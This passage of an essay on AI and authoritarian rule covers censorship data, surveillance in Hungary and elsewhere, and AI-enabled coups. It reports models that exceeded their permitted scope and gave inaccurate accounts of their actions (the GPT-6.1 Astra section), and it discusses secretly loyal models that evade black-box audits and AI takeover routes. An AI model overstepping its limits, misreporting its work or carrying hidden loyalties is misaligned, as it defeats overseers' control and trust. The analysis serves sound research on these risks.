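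Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) reply in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI is more likely to feed a regime's errors back to it. Farrell (2023) summarises the argument in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*. Officials falsify the data, the same weakness that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe, and models add errors of their own. If police patrol one district more heavily, they record more crime there, so the software sends them back. Such loops can occur anywhere, but in a democracy journalists, courts and the people affected have a better chance of exposing them.

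Farrell admits that the essay offered plausible claims and little proof. He thinks better evidence comes from Eddie Yang, a political scientist who also worked on the study of state media. Yang used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and a Chinese company's model for scoring how politically sensitive a post was. According to Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), Yang found that the AI censored less accurately where censorship and repression had already been heavier. People had learned to avoid dangerous subjects, so there were few examples of them for the software to learn from.

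Adding more Weibo posts barely helped, because they had the same gaps. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where users could speak more freely, improved the accuracy significantly. Law is less optimistic that foreign posts would help censors. He points out that people on Chinese platforms use puns and code words that are rare on foreign ones, and that studies simulating the addition of foreign posts found it did not make up for the biased domestic data. Both accounts can be true if foreign posts fill only some of the gaps.

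Yang's experiment tests how well software recognises forbidden posts, which is relevant to detecting opposition early. It doesn't measure how well leaders understand the country. It also predates today's language models, which were trained on far more text from outside China and may be better at interpreting new puns.

### How censorship can hide a grievance

A made-up example shows how a model could miss a serious local problem. Suppose a chemical plant poisons the wells in one county, angering 20,000 people, while potholes anger 2,000 people in the next county. One in ten angry people would post a complaint if they felt safe. Everyone feels safe complaining about potholes, but the plant belongs to a powerful official's family, so only a tenth of those who would otherwise post about the wells dare to. Censors then delete nine in ten of those posts.

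| | Poisoned wells | Potholes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who are angry | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Would post if they felt safe | 2,000 | 200 |
| Actually post | 200 | 200 |
| Posts left after deletion | 20 | 200 |

A model that reads the remaining posts will rate the potholes as ten times more serious than the wells, even though ten times as many people are angry about the wells. If the platform has kept the deleted posts and gives them to the model, it will rate the two problems as equally serious. The rest of the error comes from the 1,800 complaints that people never wrote, which no archive contains.

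Analysts could correct for the silence if they knew that only one person in ten had dared to post. But this share depends on how frightened people are, which varies by topic and can change quickly. If a child dies and people stop caring about the risk, complaints about the wells could jump from 200 to 2,000 in a day even though no more people are angry than before, and the government would mistake a long-standing crisis for a sudden one.

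Behavioural data would help rulers detect poisoned wells. Bottled water sales and clinic visits would rise, and censors have no reason to delete these records. But a model has to learn from past cases what a rise in water sales means. If county officials blamed earlier poisonings on hot weather, the model will learn to report a heat wave. The regime could then be misled by its own errors, even though the sales figures are accurate. An independent inspector could test the wells, but only if a superior wanted to know the result.

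Behaviour is therefore more useful for finding out what has happened to people than whom they blame. A ruler may discover that residents of a county are ill but not that they have stopped believing the Party will help them.

### How well the reply holds up

China's censors probably leave up more complaints than the example assumes. Research that Pan and Xu cite found that the censors allow much criticism of the government and concentrate on posts that could lead to collective action. In that case, many of the posts about the wells would stay up until somebody proposed a march. The government also has other sources of information. Farrell notes that authoritarian regimes run secret opinion polls and petition systems. Even an inaccurate picture from AI would be useful to a ruler if it were better than the county official's report.

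Leaders also do not have to rely on the models they give the public. The 2023 rules cover services offered to the public, so a ministry could keep an uncensored model for its own analysts. Farrell, Newman and Wallace's argument applies less strongly to such a model. But the model would still lack any complaints that people never wrote down, and officials would still decide which of its conclusions to pass on.

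A ruler would also have to want honest advice. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a mathematical model in which repression makes losing power more dangerous for a dictator, who then chooses advisers for loyalty over competence and makes worse decisions. A language model has no career to protect, so it could in principle give him information that his ministers withhold. But a company that sells it to the government has good reason to make it agreeable. Ordinary officials may also use the censored models. A 2025 government plan calls for new AI tools to be in use across more than 70 percent of key economic and governance areas by 2027. If officials draft their reports with models that avoid sensitive subjects, the reports will leave out those subjects too. There is no public evidence of this yet.

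Farrell observes that autocracies depend on freer countries for some of their accurate information. Yang's result suggests that if democracies adopted the same controls, their citizens would begin to censor themselves too, and autocrats would lose this source. Convergence could therefore protect a regime from outside criticism but make it harder for the regime to notice its own mistakes.

Current evidence shows that a state can shape the answers a model gives the public, and suggests that repression can make censorship software less accurate. It can't show whether China's leaders now understand their citizens better than their predecessors did. Finding out would require comparing what leaders believed with what people thought, and the government keeps its own assessments secret.

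Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) report in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that recorded protests in China have continued to rise as digital control has grown. This may mean that the government fails to notice grievances in time, or that it notices them and tolerates small protests. The government may have dropped its pandemic restrictions in 2022 because the protests told it something new, or because they made a known problem too damaging to ignore. Leaked internal assessments from the weeks before those protests would be better evidence of what the government knew than any test of a chatbot.

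## AI surveillance in democracies

Some democracies use the same kinds of tools as China. Thirteen British police forces, for example, have vans with cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a list of suspects. But a police force that has to answer to courts, elected politicians and journalists may use a camera very differently from one that doesn't, so the adoption claim is true only if those checks weaken as well.

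### Six systems from six countries

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez compare AI systems across different kinds of regime. They treat authoritarianism as a set of practices that any government can adopt, and not only as a type of regime. They chose systems that met four criteria:

- credible evidence that the system uses AI
- a role in surveillance, predictive policing or control of information
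- use in countries with different political systems, according to ratings by Freedom House and the V-Dem Institute
- enough public documentation in English

Four of the six systems come from countries that these organisations rate as democracies. They are Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras in the United States; the British vans; SlimmeCheck, which Amsterdam built to detect welfare fraud; and Lavender, which the Israeli military has used to identify people in Gaza as militants. The other two are the IJOP platform in Xinjiang and Sfera, which lets passengers on the Moscow metro pay with their faces.

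The researchers followed each system through ten stages: the original idea, its public justification, procurement, design and development, integration with other systems, testing, rollout, oversight, safeguards and current state. They looked for features that could contribute to any of six characteristics of authoritarian rule drawn from earlier research, mostly in political science. They found these features in both democracies and autocracies, in varying combinations, although they had expected them to differ greatly between regimes. The American, British, Russian and Chinese systems, for instance, all combine data from many sources.

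### Licence plates in America and faces in Moscow

Flock Safety is a private company with cameras in more than 6,000 American cities. Its customers include businesses and homeowners' associations, which own the data their cameras collect and can share it with the police. Moscow's city government introduced Sfera as a modern way to pay fares. The table below gives the study's findings on Flock and Sfera.

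| Characteristic | Flock Safety (United States) | Sfera (Russia) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coercive capacity: the executive's control of force and other kinds of compulsion | Links to state and FBI databases, some reportedly out of date | Links to passport, public service and local government databases |
| Accountability erosion: the loss of oversight | Looser rules for private owners; informal sharing that helps federal agencies avoid state laws | A 2022 law on biometric data that exempts police and intelligence agencies |
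| Symbolic safeguards: checks that nobody really enforces | Police must log a reason for each search but often enter vague ones | None listed |
| Information control: control of information channels, including invasive surveillance | None listed | Police used the system to identify protesters and had detained 141 people by 2022 |
| Anticipatory repression: coercion in advance | None listed | Police arrested past protesters before major holidays |
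| Boundary control: the exclusion of particular groups | None listed | None listed |

The two systems share only the first two characteristics. The Moscow arrests were a clear case of preventive repression, because the police detained people before anyone had planned a protest. The study lists nothing comparable for Flock, although it cites reports of serious abuse. 404 Media reported that a Texas officer had searched licence-plate cameras nationwide for a woman who had had an abortion, and CalMatters reported that California police were illegally sharing plate data with federal immigration agencies. The requirement to log a reason did little to restrain such searches, but it left records that investigators could examine.

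The full results follow regime type more closely than the study's conclusion suggests. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, points out that information control and anticipatory repression appear only in the Chinese and Russian systems, while symbolic safeguards appear only in the American and Israeli ones. This could be chance, since a characteristic assigned at random to two of the six systems would fall on the two autocracies' systems one time in 15. It could also reflect how the researchers sorted their evidence, because their definition of information control includes invasive surveillance, which could easily cover a camera network in 6,000 cities. Symbolic safeguards may be absent from the Chinese and Russian systems because a government that faces no real checks has little need for them.

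Six chosen cases can't show how common these features are. The researchers needed well-documented systems, and journalists and auditors mostly document controversial ones, so the researchers were likely to find troubling features in all six. They would have found this whether 5 percent or 95 percent of democracies' AI systems had such features. The study also can't show a trend, because the researchers gathered most of their sources in July and August 2025 and had no earlier survey for comparison, though they report that Flock, the British vans, IJOP and Sfera were all expanding. Lavender is also a poor guide to how a democracy treats its own citizens, because Israel's military used it in a war, on people who can't vote in Israel.

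The researchers looked only for features that enable authoritarian practices and left features that restrain those practices for later work. This is the most important limit on the adoption claim. The study therefore shows that democracies and autocracies share some methods, but it provides much less evidence about whether citizens are better protected in one than in the other.

### Evidence from more countries

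Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology*, published in October 2026, covers facial recognition, spyware, social media monitoring, extraction of data from mobile phones, and interception of communications. The London-based campaign group concludes that both democratic and authoritarian governments use these technologies in ways that erode human rights. EDRi's summary of the report, *New report documents authoritarian use of technology across the globe*, lists cases including facial recognition in Britain and Brazil, and the monitoring of protesters' social media in Colombia, Mexico and Britain. Both kinds of government have also used spyware against journalists and opposition politicians.

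The report covers many more places than the six-system study, but it is also a collection of troubling examples. Privacy International believes these examples show "a wider emerging trend", but showing a trend would require counting such cases in the same way over several years. The report's definition of authoritarian use is also broad enough to include making surveillance seem normal, which might apply to any city with many cameras. The spyware cases are the most relevant to pluralism because they involve people whose work is to scrutinise or replace a government.

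Argentina, which still holds competitive elections, provides better evidence that checks can weaken. Amnesty International's *Argentina* describes how the national government expanded its surveillance and intelligence powers between December 2023 and December 2025, mainly through decrees and resolutions that parliament never debated.

### Purchased data and immigration enforcement in the United States

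American agencies often need a court's approval to demand records from a phone company, but they can sometimes get around this check by buying similar information from commercial data sellers. Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, explains how such data could expose an anonymous critic. If someone who posts about protests under a false name once used the same account to log in to a delivery service, that login can tie the account to their real name and perhaps their home address. An agency that buys the data can then work out who their contacts are.

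Ball's article begins with an explicitly hypothetical scenario in which the FBI runs hundreds of AI personas that join protesters' private chat groups, so the police know the plans before anyone reaches the street. He claims that the technology already exists and that an administration could at least argue that current law allows this use.

He also suggests that earlier mass surveillance had less effect than people feared because the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, collected far more data than it could analyse. When Edward Snowden revealed the scale of this collection, the agency struggled to name successes. Ball writes that it could point to one $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. The philosopher Seth Lazar told Ball that individual rights survive for now because of "the good fortune of incompetence". Language models can now do much of the analysis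 that the agency could not.

This is plausible for people who organise public protests, since they have to tell others where to meet. It is less plausible for people who hide their plans. A model that reads everyone's messages to find the few people who do this will still produce mostly false positives, as in the Xinjiang example.

These tools affect people most directly in immigration enforcement. Bernard mentions recent scrutiny of tools that developers are building for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to identify people to deport. Privacy International's report also covers how the State Department checks student visa applicants' social media. A student who hopes to study in America therefore has a reason to avoid writing about politics, even while living in another country. Governments have always had wide discretion over whom they admit, so checking applicants is a less radical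 change than checking citizens would be.

Non-citizens can't vote, and many have weaker legal protection than citizens, so using intrusive tools on them is less politically risky. The same was true, to a far greater degree, of Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang. But cameras that help find an immigrant's car also record everyone else's. Police in California broke a state law meant to keep license plate data from federal immigration agencies.

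### Hungary's facial recognition law and the 2026 election

Hungary is a rare test of whether surveillance powers keep a government in office. On 18 March 2025 its parliament, where Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party had a majority, effectively banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify attendees. bne IntelliNews reported that critics feared a "Chinese-style digital surveillance state" in which police could punish protesters remotely and would need fewer visible crackdowns.

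*Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2025), by the Hungarian rights groups Háttér Society, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, explains how the law works. Police could already use facial recognition in criminal investigations and, from 2024, for petty offences that carry a prison sentence. The 2025 law extended it to all petty offences, including attending a banned march, which carries a fine of up to €500. An officer opens a case and submits a picture, perhaps from a street camera or police video. Software compares it with a national register and returns the five closest matches, from which the police may select a suspect. According to Qubit's *A Tisza-kormány feladata lenne az arcfelismerő rendszerekről szóló törvény eltörlése* (2026), the register uses photographs from identity cards, driving licences and passports, so it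 includes most Hungarians.

At most one of the five matches can be the person in the picture, so at least four are wrong, and much depends on the officer's choice. Officials refused to tell the Civil Liberties Union how accurate the software is, and the police said they kept no figures on wrongful identifications. Anyone who covers their face at a protest to avoid the cameras risks up to a year in prison.

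The law faced its biggest test at Budapest Pride in June 2025. The mayor announced that the city would hold the march as a municipal event, hoping this would exempt it from the ban, but the police banned it anyway. *World Report 2026; Hungary* describes the march as the largest Pride in the country's history, with hundreds of thousands of marchers. The authorities then announced that they would not fine the participants.

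The size of the crowd may help explain that decision. If 200,000 people had each received the maximum fine, the total would have been €100 million, but the police would have had to process 200,000 offences. When the Civil Liberties Union asked how the police would handle thousands of identifications at once, they answered only that they could merge related cases. Software can identify a crowd much faster than officials can prosecute it, so this kind of law threatens a small march more than a huge one.

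Organisers had less protection. The authorities pursued criminal cases against two men they could find without facial recognition. Police questioned the organiser of a smaller Pride march in the city of Pécs as a criminal suspect and recommended charges, and prosecutors charged Budapest's mayor in January 2026.

Orbán lost the April 2026 election after 16 years in power, despite his government's surveillance powers, and Péter Magyar's Tisza party won a two-thirds majority in parliament. This is weaker evidence against the durability claim than it seems, because the powers were directed at demonstrations rather than voting, and the police had not used them to punish people at the largest banned march. A government that had spent years using facial recognition to find and intimidate opposition activists might have done better. The law may also have lost Fidesz votes or won it some, and we can't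 tell which from one election result.

The election is better evidence about the adoption claim. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) describes how Fidesz had concentrated power in the executive, weakened the courts and pressured independent media. But enough competition survived for voters to remove it from power. The result shows that a state can give its police a tool associated with China and still have a government that citizens can vote out. It doesn't prove that the election was fair, because governments sometimes lose unfair elections.

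### How well the checks work

Defenders of democratic institutions can answer the adoption claim by pointing out that democracies can reverse their decisions. Amsterdam did so with SlimmeCheck, the only one of the six systems that officials are known to have formally dismantled. The software was meant to predict which welfare applications deserved investigation. During testing, its developers found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch citizens or had a non-Western nationality. The city commissioned further bias audits with outside evaluators, published the pilot results and dropped the program. Officials cited data showing that it performed worse than the process it was meant to replace.

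Britain's facial recognition vans also had outside evaluators and published trial results, yet the government is expanding their use. Researchers from the University of Essex found that officers had wide freedom to decide when using the vans was proportionate. Britain has no specific law on facial recognition and relies on a patchwork of recommendations. The outcomes may differ partly because SlimmeCheck didn't work well, so Amsterdam gave up little by abandoning it. Police who think facial recognition helps them catch suspects have a strong reason to keep it, and evidence that it works would strengthen their case. A performance evaluation can therefore stop an ineffective tool, but citizens who object to an effective one need a law or a political majority to stop it.

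The European Union does have such a law, the AI Act, which it adopted in 2024. The Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions, and the ban has applied since 2025. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who works on AI, said in Biometric Update's *Hungary to use FRT for LGBTQ+ surveillance* that police may not use it on peaceful protesters "unless they are linked to serious crimes, like homicide, terrorism". The legal analysis *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights* concluded that Hungary's law also breaks the Act. The three Hungarian groups argue that it does because police can open a case during a march and get matches almost at once.

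The word "live" leaves a large gap in the ban. Karolina Iwańska of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which worked on an analysis of the Hungarian law, told a forum in Budapest that the ban covers immediate comparison but not comparison after an event. A marcher who fears a fine has just as much reason to fear being identified the following week. Máté Szabó, professional director of the Civil Liberties Union, said at the same forum that the cameras at Pride had already delivered their message, although the police took no action against the marchers.

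Governments can also justify surveillance on grounds of terrorism or national security. Iwańska said that some European governments had already cited terrorism to monitor environmental activists, and that only a country's own institutions can review a claim of national security. People therefore have the least protection against misuse of the exception in countries where the government has weakened those institutions.

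Courts had mixed success against bans on LGBT events in Hungary. In June 2025 organisers of another LGBT event won two appeals in the Supreme Court, but the police banned the event again each time. The same court upheld the ban on Pécs Pride. In April 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 2021 law behind these bans, which restricted how media and schools could portray gay and transgender people, violated EU law. By then the law was almost five years old and Orbán had just lost the election. Under the new government, police authorised the 2026 Pride march because of the ruling, and parliament repealed the restrictions in October, according to Știrile ProTV's *Ungaria abrogă legea anti-LGBTIQ+ a lui Viktor Orban, condamnată de justiția europeană*. The ruling provided a legal reason for the change, but it took an election to bring in a government willing to act on it.

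That government has been slower to give up the surveillance powers it inherited. Metro Weekly's *Hungary Removes Anti-LGBTQ Provisions From Orbán-Era Law* (2026) reports Human Rights Watch's warning that the reform kept other provisions that police had used to ban Pride. In early September, Szabó said the government had not yet changed the facial recognition law, which parliament had passed in a week and could repeal as quickly. Most speakers at the forum wanted an independent body to supervise facial recognition, and wanted the authorities to notify anyone they identified with it. Szabó warned that many Hungarians trust the new government, and that it is easy to judge a surveillance power by how the people now in office would use it. Every later government will have the same power unless parliament repeals the law.

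## Seizing power with AI in place of soldiers and officials

A facial recognition law has no effect until police open cases and make arrests, which they can decline to do. Coups depend even more on people being willing to carry them out. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the state security service, tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Together they commanded nearly all the country's soldiers and police. They sent tanks into Moscow and planned to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. But officers of Alpha, the KGB's elite assault unit, refused to attack, other units also held back, and the coup collapsed within three days.

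In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check. One person might use AI to do the work of soldiers and officials, and so wouldn't have to win their support. If they are right, AI could meet the condition of obedient enforcement much more fully than any system now in use. Their argument is about future AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and political strategy. At the time, they considered AI far short of that.

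### Why a plotter needs other people

In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, a book about military coups by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. According to Singh, soldiers want above all to avoid fighting one another, so most join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore have to convince each unit that the others have already accepted the new government, which is why they capture radio stations. Some also call the senior officers to a meeting, announce that everyone present supports the coup, and wait to see whether anybody objects.

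This lets a minority win. A tenth of the army may be enough if the rest don't know that most of their colleagues still support the old government. But expectations can also hurt the plotters. Alpha's refusal in 1991 showed everyone else that the coup might fail.

Replacing people with machines might matter so much because a plot that depends on many people can fail if any one of them refuses. Suppose a plan needs 20 commanders, and each is 95 percent likely to obey. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 percent. If copies of a single AI system, also 95 percent likely to obey, took their places, the chance that all of them obey could be close to 95 percent, because copies with the same training would tend to obey or refuse together. Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent. Even so, a plotter who needs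 many people has many chances to fail, and each person he approaches may also report him.

### Open loyalty to one leader

An army or ministry might openly use AI that puts its leader's orders first. This requires AI that can replace people, and pressure to deploy it, for example during a confrontation with a rival power. It also requires somebody to give the leader's orders too much weight, which can happen without a plot. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that current law might allow the US military to program robots simply to follow the president's instructions.

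Today's military AI follows instructions, but human operators are responsible for keeping its use legal. If an army removes the operators without changing the software, no one is left to refuse an illegal order.

The change might be less visible in a civil service. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. With cheap AI officials, a president could have every opponent's tax return audited, or enforce every minor regulation against a hostile newspaper. Human officials given such orders can delay them, leak them to the press or resign. Forethought is especially concerned about AI replacing staff in institutions meant to restrain the leader, such as electoral commissions.

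### Hidden loyalties

An AI system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve the institution that uses it, but works for somebody else under certain conditions. For this to happen, someone has to alter the system's training without colleagues noticing, the alteration has to survive testing, and the institution has to adopt the system. Forethought judged in 2025 that secretly giving a prominent model such a loyalty would be very difficult, because it took a lot of technical work and any deception models were then capable of was easy to detect.

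Automation could remove the first obstacle. If a chief executive replaced his engineers with AI systems that obeyed him, few people would be left to notice what the systems were building. He could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could build the same loyalty into its successors. By the time an army inspected its new weapons, the loyalty might have passed through several generations of AI, and the army might rely on the same company's AI to inspect them.

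There is already some evidence that such loyalties can be hard to find. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes tests on models that researchers had trained to be loyal to a particular person or organisation. In a black-box audit, the auditor can question the model but can't examine how it works inside. The researchers checked 20 outputs from each trained model by hand and found the loyal behaviour in 40 to 70 percent of them. But when the prompts were extreme, 70 percent of the outputs from the smallest model without this training also looked loyal, so an auditor may be unable to tell whether a suspicious answer reflects a hidden loyalty. The samples were small, and the results don't show that a hidden loyalty would escape an auditor who could also examine the training data.

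### Exclusive access to superior systems

Someone could also seize power without loyal AI in the army if he had much better AI than everyone else for political strategy, propaganda, hacking and weapons design. In a normal power struggle, courts, opposition parties and journalists can work out what a leader is doing and respond. They would find this much harder if he had the equivalent of millions of expert advisers and they had none.

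Forethought expects access to the best AI models to narrow in stages. Rising costs reduce the number of companies that can build them. One of these companies automates its own research and pulls ahead, and it keeps its most dangerous systems from the public for safety reasons. Once AI does the research, most employees no longer need access to those systems either, so only a few executives or government officials still have it.

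The size of the lead matters a great deal. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that in the first four months after a company fully automates AI research, better software alone will produce three years' worth of progress at recent rates. A competitor four months behind would then be as far behind as GPT-2 was behind ChatGPT. The report also gives some reasons to doubt that access will narrow that much. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling by a factor of three each year, so poorer developers could often catch up within a year or two. The number of organisations training models near the frontier had also been growing.

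### Heads of government, officers and companies

Political scientists use the terms executive coup and self-coup for cases where a head of government who holds office legally removes the checks on his power, often one at a time. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. He thinks AI makes such a coup considerably more plausible, partly because a president can openly introduce AI systems loyal to him and give a respectable reason for each one.

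In the same interview, from August 2025, he named Hungary as perhaps the best recent example of a democracy losing its checks. Eight months later, voters removed Prime Minister Viktor Orbán. Voters can evidently reverse an incomplete executive coup while elections still count, but this reversal depended on people running the election and accepting the result. If AI systems loyal to Orbán had run the electoral commission and the police, fewer people would have been able to insist that he leave.

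Davidson considers the danger greatest in countries such as China and Russia, whose leaders have already removed most checks on their power. AI would protect the existing ruler there, perhaps indefinitely. Replacing generals with obedient machines would prevent coups by insiders, the most common way rulers lose office in Svolik's count. But the ruler would then have most reason to fear the engineers who maintained the machines.

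Military officers command force directly but have no legal right to govern. In established democracies, their colleagues are loyal to the constitution and expect the same of others. Robots help a general plotting a coup only if they obey him alone, because if the army divides command of them among many officers, he still has to win those officers over. Davidson thinks the people who buy and configure military software might be better placed to seize power than the generals who use it.

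Leaders of AI companies have the best AI by default, but no lawful claim to command an army. They would have to take control of a state's forces or build their own. Davidson calls the second option "self-built hard power" in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Both would require secrecy. He told AXRP that a test invented five years later might expose a hidden loyalty in a stored copy of a model. Armies will also use hundreds of specialised systems, and secretly controlling all of them may be very hard while military contractors review the designs and security officers look for foreign spies. A company leader might conclude that he would probably be caught. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson doesn't think anyone at a leading AI company is planning a coup today.

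### Safeguards and who would enforce them

The main safeguards that Forethought proposes try to preserve the checks that human staff and competing institutions now provide.

| Safeguard | What it would preserve | Who would have to enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI systems obey the law and refuse to help with a coup | Subordinates who can say no | Developers, through training; governments, through contracts and legislation |
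| No single person commands enough military AI for a coup | The need to persuade other officers | The armed forces, with oversight from legislatures and possibly courts |
| Auditors check for hidden loyalties, with access to the model's internals and training data | Inspection by outsiders | Independent auditors, if developers admit them |
| Armies use AI from several developers | Forces that one company can't control | Officials who buy military equipment |
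| Developers share powerful systems with legislators, auditors and their own staff | Opponents who can compete | Developers and governments |

A rule that AI must obey the law helps least when people disagree about what the law is. Suppose a president declares an emergency and the supreme court rules the declaration invalid. A cautious designer might have military AI do nothing until humans resolve the dispute. But Davidson points out that if 10 percent of the machines were secretly loyal to a coup plotter and the other 90 percent stood aside, the plotter could win. To prevent this, the system would have to recognise and resist a coup, and many people would be reluctant to trust software with that judgement.

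A leader with a parliamentary majority can also change the law first, as Orbán did before the 2025 Pride march. The report acknowledges that its safeguards are designed for democracies. In China, an AI system that obeyed the law would mostly be obeying the Communist Party.

These rules are hard to enforce because the people they bind often control the enforcers. A president directs the departments that decide what military robots must do, and a chief executive can usually grant himself access to any system in his company. Forethought therefore has some hope that contracts will help, since a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. But a company that can restrict what an elected government does with its own army has gained political power. Buying from several companies limits that power, as long as they don't all build their products with the same developer's AI.

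A determined leader could remove some of these safeguards. The report's best argument for adopting them anyway is that many people who would never plan a coup might still take power if an easy opportunity appeared. Dividing command of military robots in advance would leave fewer people with that opportunity.

### Human soldiers and rival machines

For now, people carry most of the weapons and run the power stations, ports and fuel depots that armies depend on. Even after a successful coup, a government needs their cooperation. Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular throughout society that it eventually handed power back to a more democratic one. He expects that sufficiently capable AI could replace the people such a government relies on.

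This objection will weaken as armies automate, and a plotter wouldn't have to wait for full automation. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when nobody else intervened. But soldiers might be more willing to fight a coup by robots, at least if they thought they could win. On Singh's account, soldiers stand aside partly because they don't want to kill soldiers from their own country, and they would have no such reluctance to destroy machines.

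People other than the plotter would also have AI. A legislature could use it to spot an illegal order hidden in a long document, and a rival company's systems could monitor military robots for suspicious behaviour. If another company's AI controlled half of the army, a plotter whose secretly loyal model controlled the other half might still fail to seize power.

This objection still holds as AI improves if all the leading developers advance at about the same rate, because more capable AI then strengthens the defenders as well as the plotter. It becomes much weaker if one developer pulls far ahead or a government merges the developers into a single national project. Forethought therefore advises against such a merger unless other dangers make it necessary.

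### Whether a ruler could trust the machines

A ruler who replaced his soldiers with machines would need to be sure that the machines obeyed him. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Scott Veitch argues that authoritarian states are as likely as democracies to lose control of autonomous AI, because their threats don't work on programs. He uses "a-legality" to describe power that the law can't classify as legal or illegal. He expects governments, however strict, to become less able to govern autonomous AI as they build it into their basic functions.

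This argument is weaker if a ruler's engineers can shape what the machines do. Dictators threaten people because they can't choose what those people want, but they wouldn't need to threaten a model they could retrain or delete. Veitch's conclusion therefore depends largely on how much control training gives over a model, and recent evidence suggests that this control is still far from complete.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's tests. It tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and it sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*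 reports related results for GPT-6 Astra from Britain's AI Security Institute. In simulated security tests, that model sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and went ahead anyway. The institute tested it without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.

An AI system like this would be dangerous to use in a coup. A coup depends on timing and secrecy, and a system that exceeded its orders could expose the plot. If it also misreported its actions, the ruler would have the same problem he has with county officials who hide bad news.

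But whereas Alpha refused to act, the model kept going when it should have stopped, and nothing in these reports suggests that it would have refused an unjust order. OpenAI withheld the model because it didn't meet the company's standard for release, but some rulers might accept overzealous enforcers. The authorities in Xinjiang kept using a surveillance system that flagged large numbers of harmless people. A ruler would probably be less tolerant of unreliable armed robots, because they could endanger him too. The same unreliability undermines the proposed safeguards, since a model that ignores the limits of its task may also ignore a rule against helping with a coup.

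This objection won't necessarily weaken as AI improves, because more capable models aren't always more obedient. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within its limits. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. This is only one model, and OpenAI plans to investigate what went wrong, so a later version may do better on both.

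Hidden loyalties could also make it hard for a plotter to trust his own AI. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested to Davidson that a chief executive who had taught an AI system to hide a loyalty from testers should worry that it was hiding another from him. Even a one-in-20 chance of this might deter someone who already has a comfortable life. Davidson replied that the system might be able to fool only the tests it had been trained to pass, and that the company could keep better tests for itself. But he accepted that a plotter would probably have to put his AI into armies faster than his competitors, and that fear of losing control of it might make the plotter hesitate.

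Forethought argues that the danger exists whether or not developers learn to control their systems. If they do, a leader can make AI loyal to himself. If they fail without realising it, he may carry out a successful coup and later lose power to the AI, but that would not restore the previous government. Unreliable AI therefore protects citizens only if a would-be ruler recognises the problem before he acts. Systems that misreport their own actions would make the problem harder to recognise.

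## A state that no longer depends on its citizens' work

Citizens could lose their influence over a government without anyone plotting to seize power, if the government stopped needing them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen through many separate decisions to use AI because it is cheaper or better than people. This pathway mainly concerns revenue without citizens' cooperation, one of the five conditions for lasting rule.

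### What governments need from their people

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep a state attentive to their interests. People can act deliberately, above all by voting. They also have influence because the state needs their labour in the economy and the administration, their taxes, and their service in the army and police. Drawing on Charles Tilly's work on how European states formed, the researchers argue that this need helped to produce political rights. Governments built schools to get skilled workers, and gave ordinary people more of a say to get motivated soldiers. The researchers think that investment in education and the rule of law also helped to turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations.

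Automation would weaken this influence. If AI did most of the work and most of the inventing, most tax revenue would come from AI profits, and a government would gain little by keeping its people educated and healthy. Machines would replace soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order. If AI also drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might need AI to understand them, which would make official decisions harder to contest.

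Governments have strong reasons to automate anyway. AI could make administration cheaper, and AI officials wouldn't take bribes or form factions. A state that kept relying on people might also fall behind its rivals. These incentives apply to both democracies and dictatorships, so the argument supports the adoption claim as well as the durability claim. A democracy could keep holding elections while it became easier and easier for politicians to ignore voters.

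However, a government's need for workers has never been enough to make it share power. Stalin's Soviet Union needed millions of workers and conscripts but gave them no say in how it was run. Workers have leverage only if they can withhold their work, and a ruler who jails strikers can depend on workers without giving in to them. China's government depends on hundreds of millions of workers and has not offered them national elections. Automation would therefore take less political power from Chinese workers than from workers in countries with free unions.

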